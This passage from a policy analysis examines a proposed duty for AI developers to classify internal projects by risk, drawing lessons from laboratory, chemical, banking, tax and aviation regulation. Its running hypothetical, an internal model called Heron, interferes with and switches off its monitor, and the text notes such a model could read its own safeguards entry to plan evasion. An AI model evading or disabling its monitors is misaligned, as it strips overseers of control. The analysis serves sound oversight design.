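The estimate assumes that the company has already tested its models. Joshua White, the chief economist of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says of financial filings in Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* that a company must take time not only to produce a disclosure but also to verify it and "stand behind what it says". A developer that had never tested its internal models would have to spend much more, though getting such developers to test is arguably part of the duty's purpose.

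Precautions would probably cost far more than the reports. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If a law required such precautions at the higher risk levels, companies would have good reason to object to them, but much less reason to object to the reporting form. The estimate also leaves out what a company might lose if its secrets leaked.

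Fixed costs still favour large firms. The thresholds in these proposals protect small companies by exempting them, but they would also miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Any threshold involves some trade-off between protecting small companies and covering dangerous models.

However, the current system may favour large firms more than a classification duty would. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers largely missed the preview of the White House's rules for reviewing models, so the companies that have read them are the big ones. Regulators could hardly keep the criteria for a classification duty from the companies it covers, because companies can't apply criteria they haven't seen.

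### Whether regulators could use the reports

A classification report reduces harm only if somebody reads it, recognises a problem and can act on it. In California, summaries on internal use may go unread because the office that receives them has no duty to review them. The White House's task force has more political weight but may not last long enough. It first met on October 16, 2026, and has a formal term of 120 days, according to 杨's Chinese news report *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*. It would therefore expire in February 2027, after one or two quarterly reports.

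CAISI has the relevant expertise but limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time.

The number of reports need not overwhelm a regulator. Suppose five developers each list 200 projects every quarter and rate ten of them High. An examiner might need a week for each of the 50 High projects and 15 minutes for each of the other 950. That is about 56 weeks of work, which five examiners could finish within the quarter. It may be harder to find five people who understand the projects and would accept a government salary.

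Full inspections need many more people. ARI expects that the government could maintain deep expertise but probably couldn't examine every developer continuously in every area of risk. ARI would therefore start with government examiners and add accredited private ones later, if enough good ones exist.

Regulators can also be slow to settle what companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, regulators still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident. A similar delay in defining "High" would span several generations of AI models.

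### What powers a regulator would need

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. The episode is strong evidence that a government can act against an AI company, but a shutdown would be an excessive response to most entries in a classification report. For example, a regulator who learned in May that Heron could launch training runs without approval would want to see the logs first, and perhaps ask the company to restore human approval.

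ARI's plan has more of these intermediate steps. A worrying filing could lead to an examination, and the findings could lead to tighter reporting obligations for the company or influence the next safety standards. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or internal deployment immediately. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Heron would probably not meet that standard in May, but it might in August, when it switched off its monitor. The government could make its case more quickly then if it already had the entry from May.

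To prevent overreach, Anthropic's framework includes an option that would let an agency act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of risk. These violations include missing documents, an inadequate outside evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the company or its evaluator. Under this option, an official who thought a company had rated a project too low could do little unless the evaluator agreed. The agency's power would depend partly on the company's candour, which is what a regulator most needs to check.

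### False reassurance

A classification system can be useful even when some of the ratings are wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 projects from the five developers are dangerous, and the companies put 15 of these among the 50 that they rate High. A regulator that examines all 50 will examine 15 dangerous projects. Without the classification, a regulator that picked 50 projects at random would examine one dangerous project on average.

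The other five dangerous projects now have a low rating, so officials may pay less attention to them. Spot checks would help only slightly, because a random sample of 50 from the remaining 950 would probably include none of the five. The regulator would need other evidence, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors that the companies choose. If legislators cut back testing or inspections because the reports looked complete, the duty could leave the public less safe than before, even if every company classified its projects honestly, because honest people also make mistakes.

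Critics could fairly describe a duty without examiners or follow-up powers as paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Classifying projects might still do some good inside a company, because managers would have to look at every one. Stanton reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, so concern about risk can change an important schedule. But no law required the delay, and Amodei says that no incident prompted it, so it is little evidence of what a less cautious company would do after classifying its projects.

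### Why companies' promises may not be enough

Companies did a good deal voluntarily in 2026. Anthropic admitted evaluators and adopted an experimental 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. A wait like this would give a regulator time to read a classification report before the company used the model to help develop its successors. OpenAI has argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside frontier companies and how those systems drive research there.

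Amodei has a theory of how good practices spread without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

This could work well for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a safety framework. It seems much less promising for a confidential list of projects. Job candidates and customers would not know whether a company had left its riskiest project off the list, so they couldn't reward the companies that were more thorough.

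Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. The company with the most to hide is the least likely to report voluntarily. ARI adds that developers can revise their own safety commitments at will. It wants disclosure to be mandatory and uniform, which would let a regulator compare companies.

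Anthropic may benefit from such a law, since it already produces risk reports and some of its competitors would have more new work to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people have accused the company of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. That possible benefit is a reason to be careful with the details Anthropic prefers, but the argument about defection is equally good whoever makes it.

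### What the current proposals ask for

None of the main proposals asks companies to assign a common risk level to every internal project. ARI wants companies to disclose information about automated research. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) described ARI's framework as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The Center for American Progress also treats automated AI research as an urgent danger in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, but it mainly asks for a congressional committee, not a specific reporting duty.

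The White House has preferred voluntary measures. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the administration dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months, and finds a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. However, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but not published it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force and, as Daws reports, may still let the industry regulate itself. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised the possibility of a body like FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers, and warned that early design choices would decide whether it worked.

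| Proposal | What it would require for internal work | Classification or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Confidential quarterly filings on automated AI research, with extra filings after material changes | Disclosure |
| Anthropic's framework | A public risk report every six months, including internal models that are substantially riskier than released ones | Disclosure, with an assessment of each of four kinds of risk |
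| Amodei's principles | A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally | Assessment of each model, without common levels |
| Center for American Progress | A joint select committee of Congress on AI | Neither, in its main request |
| White House | Voluntary testing, and immediate reports of incidents | Disclosure of incidents |

These proposals would treat Heron differently. Anthropic's framework would include it only if it were substantially riskier than the models the company sells, and the public report might not appear until months after the change in May. Amodei's principles would require assessments in January and February if Heron counted as a frontier model, but the new permissions in May involved no new model and might not require another assessment. ARI's plan would be the most likely to catch the change in May, because Heron could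 then launch training runs before anyone could intervene, and the possibility of human intervention is one of ARI's conditions for meaningful oversight. But if the engineers had instead given Heron access to a power company's network, ARI's quarterly filings might not mention the change, because it would have had nothing to do with automated research.

Supporters of disclosure also disagree about the rest of the law. When the press reported on a draft bill from Anthropic in October, ARI criticised the bill's safety standards, compliance checks, and effect on state laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Stanton reports that they intend to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans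 may cooperate on safety.

If Congress legislates, Amodei's call for risk assessments would be the easiest of these proposals to turn into a classification duty. Legislators would need to add a common set of risk levels and extend the assessments beyond new models to new permissions and new uses of existing models.

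## Whether companies would classify honestly: evidence from other industries

A common set of risk levels would help a regulator only if companies assigned the levels honestly. A High rating could cost a company money and delay its work, which would tempt it to rate projects low. There isn't yet enough experience with AI rules to tell how strong that temptation is, but firms in other industries have long rated their own risks for regulators, and researchers have checked some of those ratings against what happened later. The results are mixed. British laboratories seem to classify their experiments reasonably well, while German banks systematically reported less risk than their loans carried.

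### Laboratories that classify their own experiments

The closest precedent for the proposed duty is a British safety law, the *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014*, which applies to work with modified organisms behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. Most of this work is research. The European Commission's *Details from individual Member States on their experience with Directive 2009/41* (2016) records that Great Britain received 1,000 notifications under the previous version of the law between June 2009 and June 2014, of which 719 were for research. The law therefore covers projects at about the same stage as a duty on internal AI work would.

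A laboratory puts each project with modified micro-organisms into one of four classes.

| Class | Risk | What must happen before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The laboratory notifies the regulator of the premises once, but not of each project |
| 2 | Low | The laboratory notifies the regulator of the project, and waits up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class |
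| 3 | Moderate | The regulator gives written consent, with up to 90 days to decide, or 45 at premises already used for such work |
| 4 | High | Same as class 3 |

The precautions a project needs determine its class. The laboratory identifies what harm the organism could do, sets a provisional level of risk, and adjusts it for the circumstances of the work. It then selects containment measures from a legal table that covers four containment levels. For each measure, the laboratory finds the lowest level at which the table requires it, and the highest of these levels becomes the class. For example, a project that needs three measures first required at levels 1, 2 and 3 is in class 3.

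This method makes a false rating easier to detect, because a laboratory that wants a lower class has to leave out a precaution, such as a ventilation system, and an inspector can see that it is missing. An AI law could copy this method by, for example, listing human approval of every training run as a level 3 precaution. Heron, the hypothetical internal model, would then be at level 3 if its developer concluded that it needed such approval. The developer could still get a lower level by deciding that approval was unnecessary, so somebody would have to review that decision.

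For projects in class 2 and above, British law requires the laboratory to take advice from a safety committee with relevant expertise. The regulator must then examine whether the class is correct. If the regulator asks for more information, the project can't start or continue until the regulator approves it in writing. The regulator can also suspend any notified project, and an appeal doesn't lift the suspension. Specialists review the notifications, according to *Consolidation of the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2000* (2014), an assessment by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

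The regulations also deal with two problems that came up in deciding what counts as an AI project. Related experiments can share one notification if they form a coherent programme, but the regulator decides whether to accept the grouping, which limits how far a laboratory can merge its work. A laboratory must immediately report any change that may significantly affect the risk, and submit a new notification if the class changes. The United Kingdom received 55 reports of significant changes in the five years to June 2014. A similar rule would have required Heron's developer to report the model's new permissions in May.

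Laboratories have some reason to choose a lower risk class. A class 2 project at premises already used for such work can start once the regulator acknowledges the notification, which should take no more than 10 working days, whereas a class 3 project may wait three months and needs stricter containment. But HSE expected some businesses to "over-comply" by applying the precautions for their most hazardous organism to all their work, presumably because one set of procedures is simpler to follow than several.

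The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but thin. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)266* (2021) reproduces a European Commission report covering 2014 to 2018. Inspectors found some projects that nobody had notified and others in the wrong class, possibly with too little containment as a result. The United Kingdom reported one accident, in which a worker in a class 2 laboratory caught an infection from a needle, partly because of an inadequate risk assessment. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the experience of Member States* (2026) covers 2022 to 2024 and no longer includes the United Kingdom. Several countries reported work that began without notification, but none reported an accident that met the legal definition.

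Neither report gives the share of projects in the wrong class, and both rely on what governments chose to tell the Commission. Still, the problems inspectors found were mostly missing documents, poor maintenance and late notifications. They would probably have found much worse problems if laboratories routinely disguised dangerous work.

The main gap is in class 1, the lowest containment level. Of 598 centres in Great Britain in August 2013, 342 worked only at this level. Individual class 1 projects need no notification, although HSE's *GMOs and the law* notes that its inspectors can examine them. If a laboratory puts a class 2 project in class 1, the regulator may not find out until an inspector visits, and European inspectors generally visit the lower classes less often. A duty to list every internal AI project, including those classified as Low, would avoid this problem.

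Prosecutions show how much detecting violations depends on inspections. BioWorld reported that the University of Edinburgh had to pay £3,500 for failing to assess the risks of some of its genetic work, which a routine inspection uncovered in June 1998. Six months later, an unscheduled inspection at Imperial College found inadequate ventilation and no equipment for dealing with a spillage in an experiment to combine the hepatitis C and dengue viruses. According to The Independent's *GM researchers created virus 'as dangerous as TB'*, the Health and Safety Executive put the risk in category 3, alongside HIV, and a court fined the college £25,000.

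A more recent case, under a neighbouring law on infectious agents, is closer to deliberate evasion. HSE's *Fine for companies following failures at high-containment facility* describes two companies that successively ran a laboratory in Devon and worked with organisms such as the typhoid bacterium without giving the required notice. One of them, Lab 21 Healthcare, knew about the requirement but kept working without giving notice for about seven months. HSE's inspector said the company had commercial motives and wanted to avoid scrutiny. Without a notice, the regulator had nothing to check, so the companies didn't need to falsify a rating. An AI company could do the same by leaving a project off its list.

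The United Kingdom received about 220 notifications in 2018. The regulator would receive a similar number in the earlier example, where five AI developers each rate ten projects High and file a total of 200 full reports a year, many of them updates on the same projects. A regulator with the right specialists can clearly review that many technical ratings.

But there are good reasons to expect AI companies to do worse than laboratories. AI developers have nothing comparable to the established lists of pathogens that biologists can start from. Physical containment is easier to inspect than software permissions, which an engineer can change in a minute. Many of the laboratories belong to universities, which lose less from a three-month delay than a company racing to train the next frontier model. The British system also requires a licence at classes 3 and 4, so its record partly reflects the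 regulator's power to refuse, which a classification duty alone would not provide.

### One chemical, many classifications

EU chemicals law sets detailed criteria for classifying hazards, but the regulator checks few of the results. Manufacturers and importers decide for themselves which hazard categories a substance belongs to, such as skin irritation or danger to aquatic life. They notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which publishes the classifications in a common inventory. A supplier may prefer a milder classification because an alarming label puts off customers.

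Many companies sell the same substance, so anyone can compare their classifications. ECHA (2012) said when it launched the inventory that some companies had classified the same substance differently, and that it had not checked the quality of the entries. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that the inventory contains many different classifications for most substances. It advises people who want the classification of a pure substance to look elsewhere.

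Disagreement on this scale doesn't prove that suppliers are dishonest. Two batches of one chemical can contain different impurities, and a fine powder may be more dangerous to breathe than a solid block. The Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *How to notify* (2024) adds that companies may interpret the same data or classification rules differently. DGUV also thinks some suppliers may report incorrect classifications because they lack data. The inventory doesn't usually give the reason for a discrepancy, so a reader can't tell whether it is honest or self-serving.

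The law requires suppliers of the same substance to "make every effort" to agree on one classification, according to a presentation by ECHA (2013). This duty is weak, because a supplier can try, fail and keep its own classification. The Commission and national authorities were still discussing self-classification in December 2021, according to the European Commission's *Impact assessment* (2022). For some substances, the EU instead sets a single harmonised classification, which goes through ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee (ECHA presentation, 2025). That resolves the disagreement but requires expert work on each substance.

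AI companies would probably disagree even more, because their own thresholds are vague. No two of them have the same internal model, so a regulator would also find it harder to tell whether a disagreement was legitimate. But some kinds of project would recur across companies. If five developers all used coding agents that could change training code without approval, and one rated its agents Low while the other four chose High, the regulator would know which company to question first. A law could make this easier by requiring companies to explain any rating that differs from the usual one for that type of project. The chemicals inventory suggests that merely collecting the ratings in one place would not make them consistent.

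### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks provide the best evidence on incentives, because anyone with the data can compare a bank's risk estimates with how many borrowers later failed to pay. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses. The Basel accords, a set of international banking rules, require more capital for riskier loans and let large banks estimate the risk with their own models once a supervisor has approved them. A lower estimate reduces the capital required, so the bank can lend more with the same capital.

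Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used data on individual loans in Germany to study the introduction of model-based regulation there. Banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they had more to gain. An earlier version of the study put the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, meaning that for every 1,000 loans, five to ten more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted.

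A recession could make even honest forecasts look too optimistic, but two findings count against that explanation. The study's first version, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, also examined default estimates for loans that remained under the older rules, where the estimates didn't determine how much capital a bank needed, and found no such error. Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans under the new rules, so they seemed to know that these loans were riskier, as Behn and colleagues noted. That makes their failure to report the risk to their supervisor hard to explain as an innocent mistake.

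In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan. The borrower's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the estimates should be similar, but banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The pattern remained when the study allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a model that generally produces low estimates. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves the bank more capital or is harder to challenge.

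In the 2014 version, Plosser and Santos found portfolio-level differences of up to one percentage point in the estimated probability of default. According to slides on the same research, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, the bias can reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, by up to 20%. For a bank with $100 billion in such assets and an 8% capital requirement, a 20% reduction would lower the capital it must hold from $8 billion to $6.4 billion.

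Poor models alone should produce errors in both directions, but the errors of low-capital banks favoured the banks. These banks might also have had worse models. Plosser and Santos found that the banks' estimates explained less of the interest rates on their loans, and so contained less information.

Large banks also underreported the risks of their securities trading more when the financial system was under stress, so their reports were least informative when supervisors most needed accurate ones. This finding comes from research by Begley and colleagues covering the periods before, during and after the global financial crisis, which the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) describes.

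An AI developer that is running out of money or has fallen behind its competitors resembles a bank that is short of capital. It has the most to lose from a delay, so its ratings deserve the most suspicion. New kinds of internal project resemble the opaque loans, because few outsiders could confidently say that a project's risk had been rated too low.

A bank gains a little from every small reduction in its risk estimate, while an AI company with three risk levels gains only if it moves a project across a boundary. This should concentrate dishonesty among borderline projects, where a regulator could look for it. However, errors would be harder to detect from outcomes in AI than in banking. Banks make thousands of loans and some borrowers default every year, so errors in their estimates eventually show up in the figures. A regulator of frontier AI would have few, if any, catastrophes to learn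 from. Incidents such as Heron's interference with its monitor would be a partial substitute, if companies reported them.

### When reporting a rating changes the rating

German banks seem to have assessed risk differently for their customers than for their supervisors. American companies responded to a tax rule by changing their internal records, which could be a worse problem for the proposed duty.

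A company takes an uncertain tax position when it claims a benefit that the tax authority might reject. If a company saves $10 million with a doubtful deduction and expects it may have to repay $4 million, it records a $4 million reserve in its accounts. Since 2010, a form called Schedule UTP has required large companies to list for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each federal tax position for which they have recorded such a reserve. The IRS can therefore use private judgements about risk, which companies made for their financial accounts, to decide which tax positions to examine.

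Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, used confidential tax returns and public accounts from 2007 to 2011 to see how companies reacted to a new tax disclosure form. The form applied first to companies with at least $100 million in assets, so Towery could compare them with their own earlier behaviour and with smaller companies that didn't yet have to file it. Once companies had to file the form, they recorded lower reserves but didn't claim fewer tax benefits, so they were apparently taking the same risks and reporting less about them.

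Other researchers had already noticed the fall in reserves, but without the tax returns they couldn't tell whether companies had become more cautious. Towery also found that reserves fell further at companies under continual audit. The IRS can't examine every position on every form, but auditors were already reading these companies' returns, so the IRS was more likely to challenge a position the companies listed.

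To remove a reserve, a company had to give its external auditor enough evidence that the position didn't need one. Companies evidently had enough discretion under the accounting standards to do this, which suggests that AI companies would also have some discretion over their risk levels under an outside audit if the criteria were loose.

Wu (2022), a dissertation on the same form, supports a more charitable interpretation. It found that companies recorded larger reserves than they needed before the form was introduced and about the right amount afterwards. Both findings could be true, because a company that lowers an excessive reserve to keep a position off the list may end up closer to what it eventually pays. But the same pressure will make a reserve too low if it was accurate to begin with.

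For AI, the most worrying possibility is that the reporting duty would undermine internal ratings that now work. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. If recording that doubt in an internal document automatically led to a filing and an inspection, managers might discourage staff from writing it down or postpone the tests that raised it. The regulator would then receive a misleading report, and the company's leaders would have worse information about their most dangerous model.

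The tax rule suggests some ways to limit this. Companies must also list positions that they expect to litigate, even without a reserve, so a low internal estimate doesn't always keep a position off the form. An AI law could go further and require companies to list every project, whatever its rating. After a critical report from a government inspector in 2018, the IRS proposed that companies also identify the legal authority against their position and the maximum tax at stake, according to *United States*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. An AI law could similarly require companies to give the best argument for rating a project at a higher level, and the highest level they can't rule out. A regulator could also rely more on records that companies need for other purposes, such as logs of which models can change which systems. A company is less likely to distort records that its engineers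 use every day.

### The assumption behind a rating

A rating can also be too low because the company misjudged how people would respond when something goes wrong. Boeing made this mistake with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the 737 MAX airliner that automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions.

Manufacturers rate each possible failure of an aircraft system as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, based on its worst likely effect. A failure that could be catastrophic requires much more analysis and must not result from the breakdown of a single part. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, although they were unfamiliar with MCAS, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in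 737 MAX probe* (2020) notes. As a result, Boeing let the software rely on a single sensor, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such errors but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. JURIST lists this conflict of interest among the five main factors investigators identified, along with pressure to keep up with a rival Airbus aircraft. The staff report also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). A modest rating makes this kind of failure more likely, because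 a busy regulator leaves the manufacturer to oversee the systems that seem less dangerous.

One disaster can't show how often manufacturers get ratings wrong, and people study this case because it ended so badly. The majority party's staff wrote the House report, which is another reason for some caution. The FAA responded to the preliminary findings by defending an "unprecedented" safety record, and flying in the United States did become extremely safe while manufacturers did much of their own assessment. Delegation can work for a long time, but the 737 MAX shows how it can fail when commercial pressure, a new kind of software and an untested assumption occur together. All three are common in AI development.

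A low estimate of harm for Heron would depend on a similar assumption, that its monitor would keep working and staff would stop a bad training run within minutes. A classification report should state such assumptions separately from the rating so somebody can test them. The company could, for example, start a suspicious training run without warning the staff on duty and measure how long they take to stop it. If they need six hours, the project's rating should rise, even though the model hasn't changed.

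### Conditions for honest classification

These cases differ too much to show the exact effect of any one rule, but they suggest which features of a classification law are likely to matter.

| What firms rate | Criteria | Comparable cases | Who checks the rating | What a higher rating costs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | Detailed, set by law | Known organisms | The regulator, from class 2 up | A wait of up to 90 days and stricter containment | Some wrong classes, at an unknown rate |
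| Chemicals | Detailed, set by law | Many suppliers of one substance | Nobody, for most entries | Stronger warnings for customers | Different classifications for most substances |
| Bank loans | General rules; the bank's own model | Loans shared between banks | Supervisors approve the model | More capital | Estimates too low where banks gained from it |
| Tax reserves | Accounting standards with room for judgement | Few | An external auditor, then perhaps the IRS | A greater chance of a challenge | Lower reserves, same tax claims |
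| Aircraft failures | Categories set by regulators | Few for new software | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's staff | More analysis and perhaps a redesign | A rating that was too low |

Legal criteria seem necessary but far from sufficient. Laboratories and chemical suppliers both have detailed rules, and the suppliers still disagree about how to classify most substances. The more useful feature of the laboratory rules is that they tie each class to particular precautions, which leaves less to opinion than a word like "severe".

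Comparable cases do more to help regulators catch understated risk than to deter companies from understating it. Low-capital banks underestimated the risk of shared loans even though other banks were reporting on the same borrowers, but comparing the reports exposed them. An AI regulator could create similar comparisons by sending every developer the same ten written descriptions of imaginary projects and asking for a risk level for each. The answers would not decide how any real project was regulated, so companies would have little reason to distort them. If a company rated an imaginary model with Heron's abilities and permissions High, and then rated Heron Low, it would have to explain the difference. A company could rate the imaginary projects low as well, but its ratings would then stand out from its competitors'.

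A regulator's power to reclassify projects is useful only if its staff are able to use it. In Britain, specialist inspectors examine every laboratory notification from class 2 up and can stop the work. Bank supervisors also had formal authority over banks' own risk models, but they faced what Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, called "manifold risks of gaming, mistake, and monitoring difficulty". An AI regulator's position would be closer to that of the bank supervisors if it had to understand each company's own method for assigning risk levels, and closer to that of the laboratory inspectors if the law set one simple method for everyone.

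The evidence is strongest that the stakes attached to a label affect how honestly companies classify, because the German default estimates were accurate when no capital depended on them. The stakes also pose the hardest problem for the proposed duty, because a risk level that changes nothing is hardly worth reporting. The paperwork alone would give a company little reason to understate a project's risk. On the earlier assumptions, a High rating would add about 78 hours of work each quarter, or roughly $90,000 a year. But if the project used $50 million of computing power a year, and the law required monitoring at the High level that cost 20% of that, as OpenAI's does, the rating would cost the company another $10 million a year, more than a hundred times as much as the paperwork.

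Legislators could reduce the temptation by tying expensive precautions to facts about a project rather than to the level the company chooses. For instance, any model that can launch training runs without approval would need monitoring, whether its developer rated it High or Low. The regulator would then use the level mainly to decide which projects to examine first. A company would still have a reason to rate a project low if it wanted to avoid attention, as Lab 21 did, so the regulator would have to examine some of the Low projects too. A company might also misreport the facts, but a false statement about whether a model can launch training runs is much easier to disprove than an optimistic opinion about how dangerous the model is.

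## What disclosure costs in competitive secrecy

The facts a regulator can check most easily are also useful to competitors. For example, a report that an internal model can launch training runs without approval gives a rival something to copy.

The competitive harm to the company depends on which part of the classification report leaks. The risk level shows that the company has reached a capability, the supporting evidence shows how it did so, and the list of projects shows what it is working toward. A law can protect each part differently.

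### One entry, as a rival would read it

Heron's developer might file an entry like this one in May. The figures are invented.

| Field | What the company writes | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Internal only, in use since February | The company has an unreleased model that it finds useful |
| Risk level | High since May | Something important changed in May |
| Ability | Usually finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person several days | How far ahead or behind the rival is |
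| Training | Matched the previous model with 40% less computing power | A cheaper training method exists |
| Use | Writes programming problems with automatic checks, to train the next product | What kind of training data to try |
| Permissions | Can launch training runs on up to 2% of the company's chips | How far the company has automated its research |
| Safeguards | A smaller model reads every command and catches 97% of known bad ones | Very little, though a thief would learn what to get past |
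| Plans | A smaller commercial model in November | When to launch a competing product |

The risk level is probably the field that reveals the least to competitors. Every frontier developer is likely to have some High projects, so a rival learns little from hearing about one more. It does learn that the work is feasible, which might persuade it to continue with an approach it was about to abandon. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical level itself, so it evidently didn't consider the level too valuable to reveal. But it released the model two days later, and it might be less willing to disclose the level of a model it meant to keep internal.

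The evidence is more valuable to competitors. The "use" field has almost enough detail for them to copy the method, and a regulator could often manage with less, since the risk level depends on Heron writing training data and hardly at all on what kind. Some figures are harder to leave out. Delaney and colleagues would have companies report how much less computing power they need each year for a given level of performance, how their spending on AI models for research compares with researchers' salaries, and how many researchers they employ at each level of seniority. These figures are good measures of automated research, but competitors would very much want them too.

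Even without technical detail, the full list could reveal more than any single entry. It would show how a company divides its effort among 200 projects, and an entry that disappeared after two quarters would suggest to rivals that the idea wasn't worth trying. Writing a short entry for every project therefore takes little staff time but can still give away a lot to competitors.

### Where a report might end up

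A regulator would have to guard these reports much as outside evaluators already guard companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who also knows which model it is. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff against confirming that it doesn't have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". Similarly, if a regulator denied that one company had filed an urgent update but declined to comment on another, it could suggest that the second company had filed one.

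In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, somebody stole a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information, but it treats both as near misses. A regulator would be a more attractive target. If five developers each listed 200 projects, one break-in could expose 1,000 entries, some of them from companies with much better security than the regulator's.

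The law could limit the loss of secrecy by keeping most of the evidence out of the regulator's database. The regulator would store each project's risk level and a brief description, and its examiners would read test results and logs at the company's offices.

Secrets are harder to protect when staff change jobs. An examiner who had spent two years reading every developer's project list would be a valuable hire for any of them, and would remember what the others were working on. A waiting period before such a move would help, because technical secrets go out of date quickly. Assigning each examiner to a single company would help more, but at least a few people would still have to see every list to notice if one developer rated its coding agents Low while four others rated theirs High.

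A foreign government might use the list differently from a rival company, to see which model was worth stealing. If it could steal Heron, it wouldn't need to know how the developer trained it. Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to become more attractive targets if companies hold back the ones that speed up AI research. They also raise the possibility that a misbehaving AI system might read the reports. Heron could plan how to evade its monitor more easily if it read the safeguards field in its own entry.

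Publication would reach all of these readers at once, along with people who want to misuse AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on biological tests could increase the risk they describe by drawing attention to ways of misusing AI. It suggests three tiers of disclosure, so that some results go to the public and others only to smaller groups.

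### When the government is also a customer

A company may also worry about what the government itself will do with a report, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

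The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A classification report could support an argument like the Pentagon's. Suppose a developer reported that its engineers could change a deployed model's behaviour within minutes. A safety regulator would probably find this reassuring, but a defence official might cite it as proof that the company could interfere with a military system.

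The government has also put pressure on Anthropic through export controls, which it used in June to take two of the company's models offline, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *When the models move faster than the rules* that the department's letter gave no defined criteria for doing so. The Center for American Progress calls the controls an implicit threat to all future frontier models.

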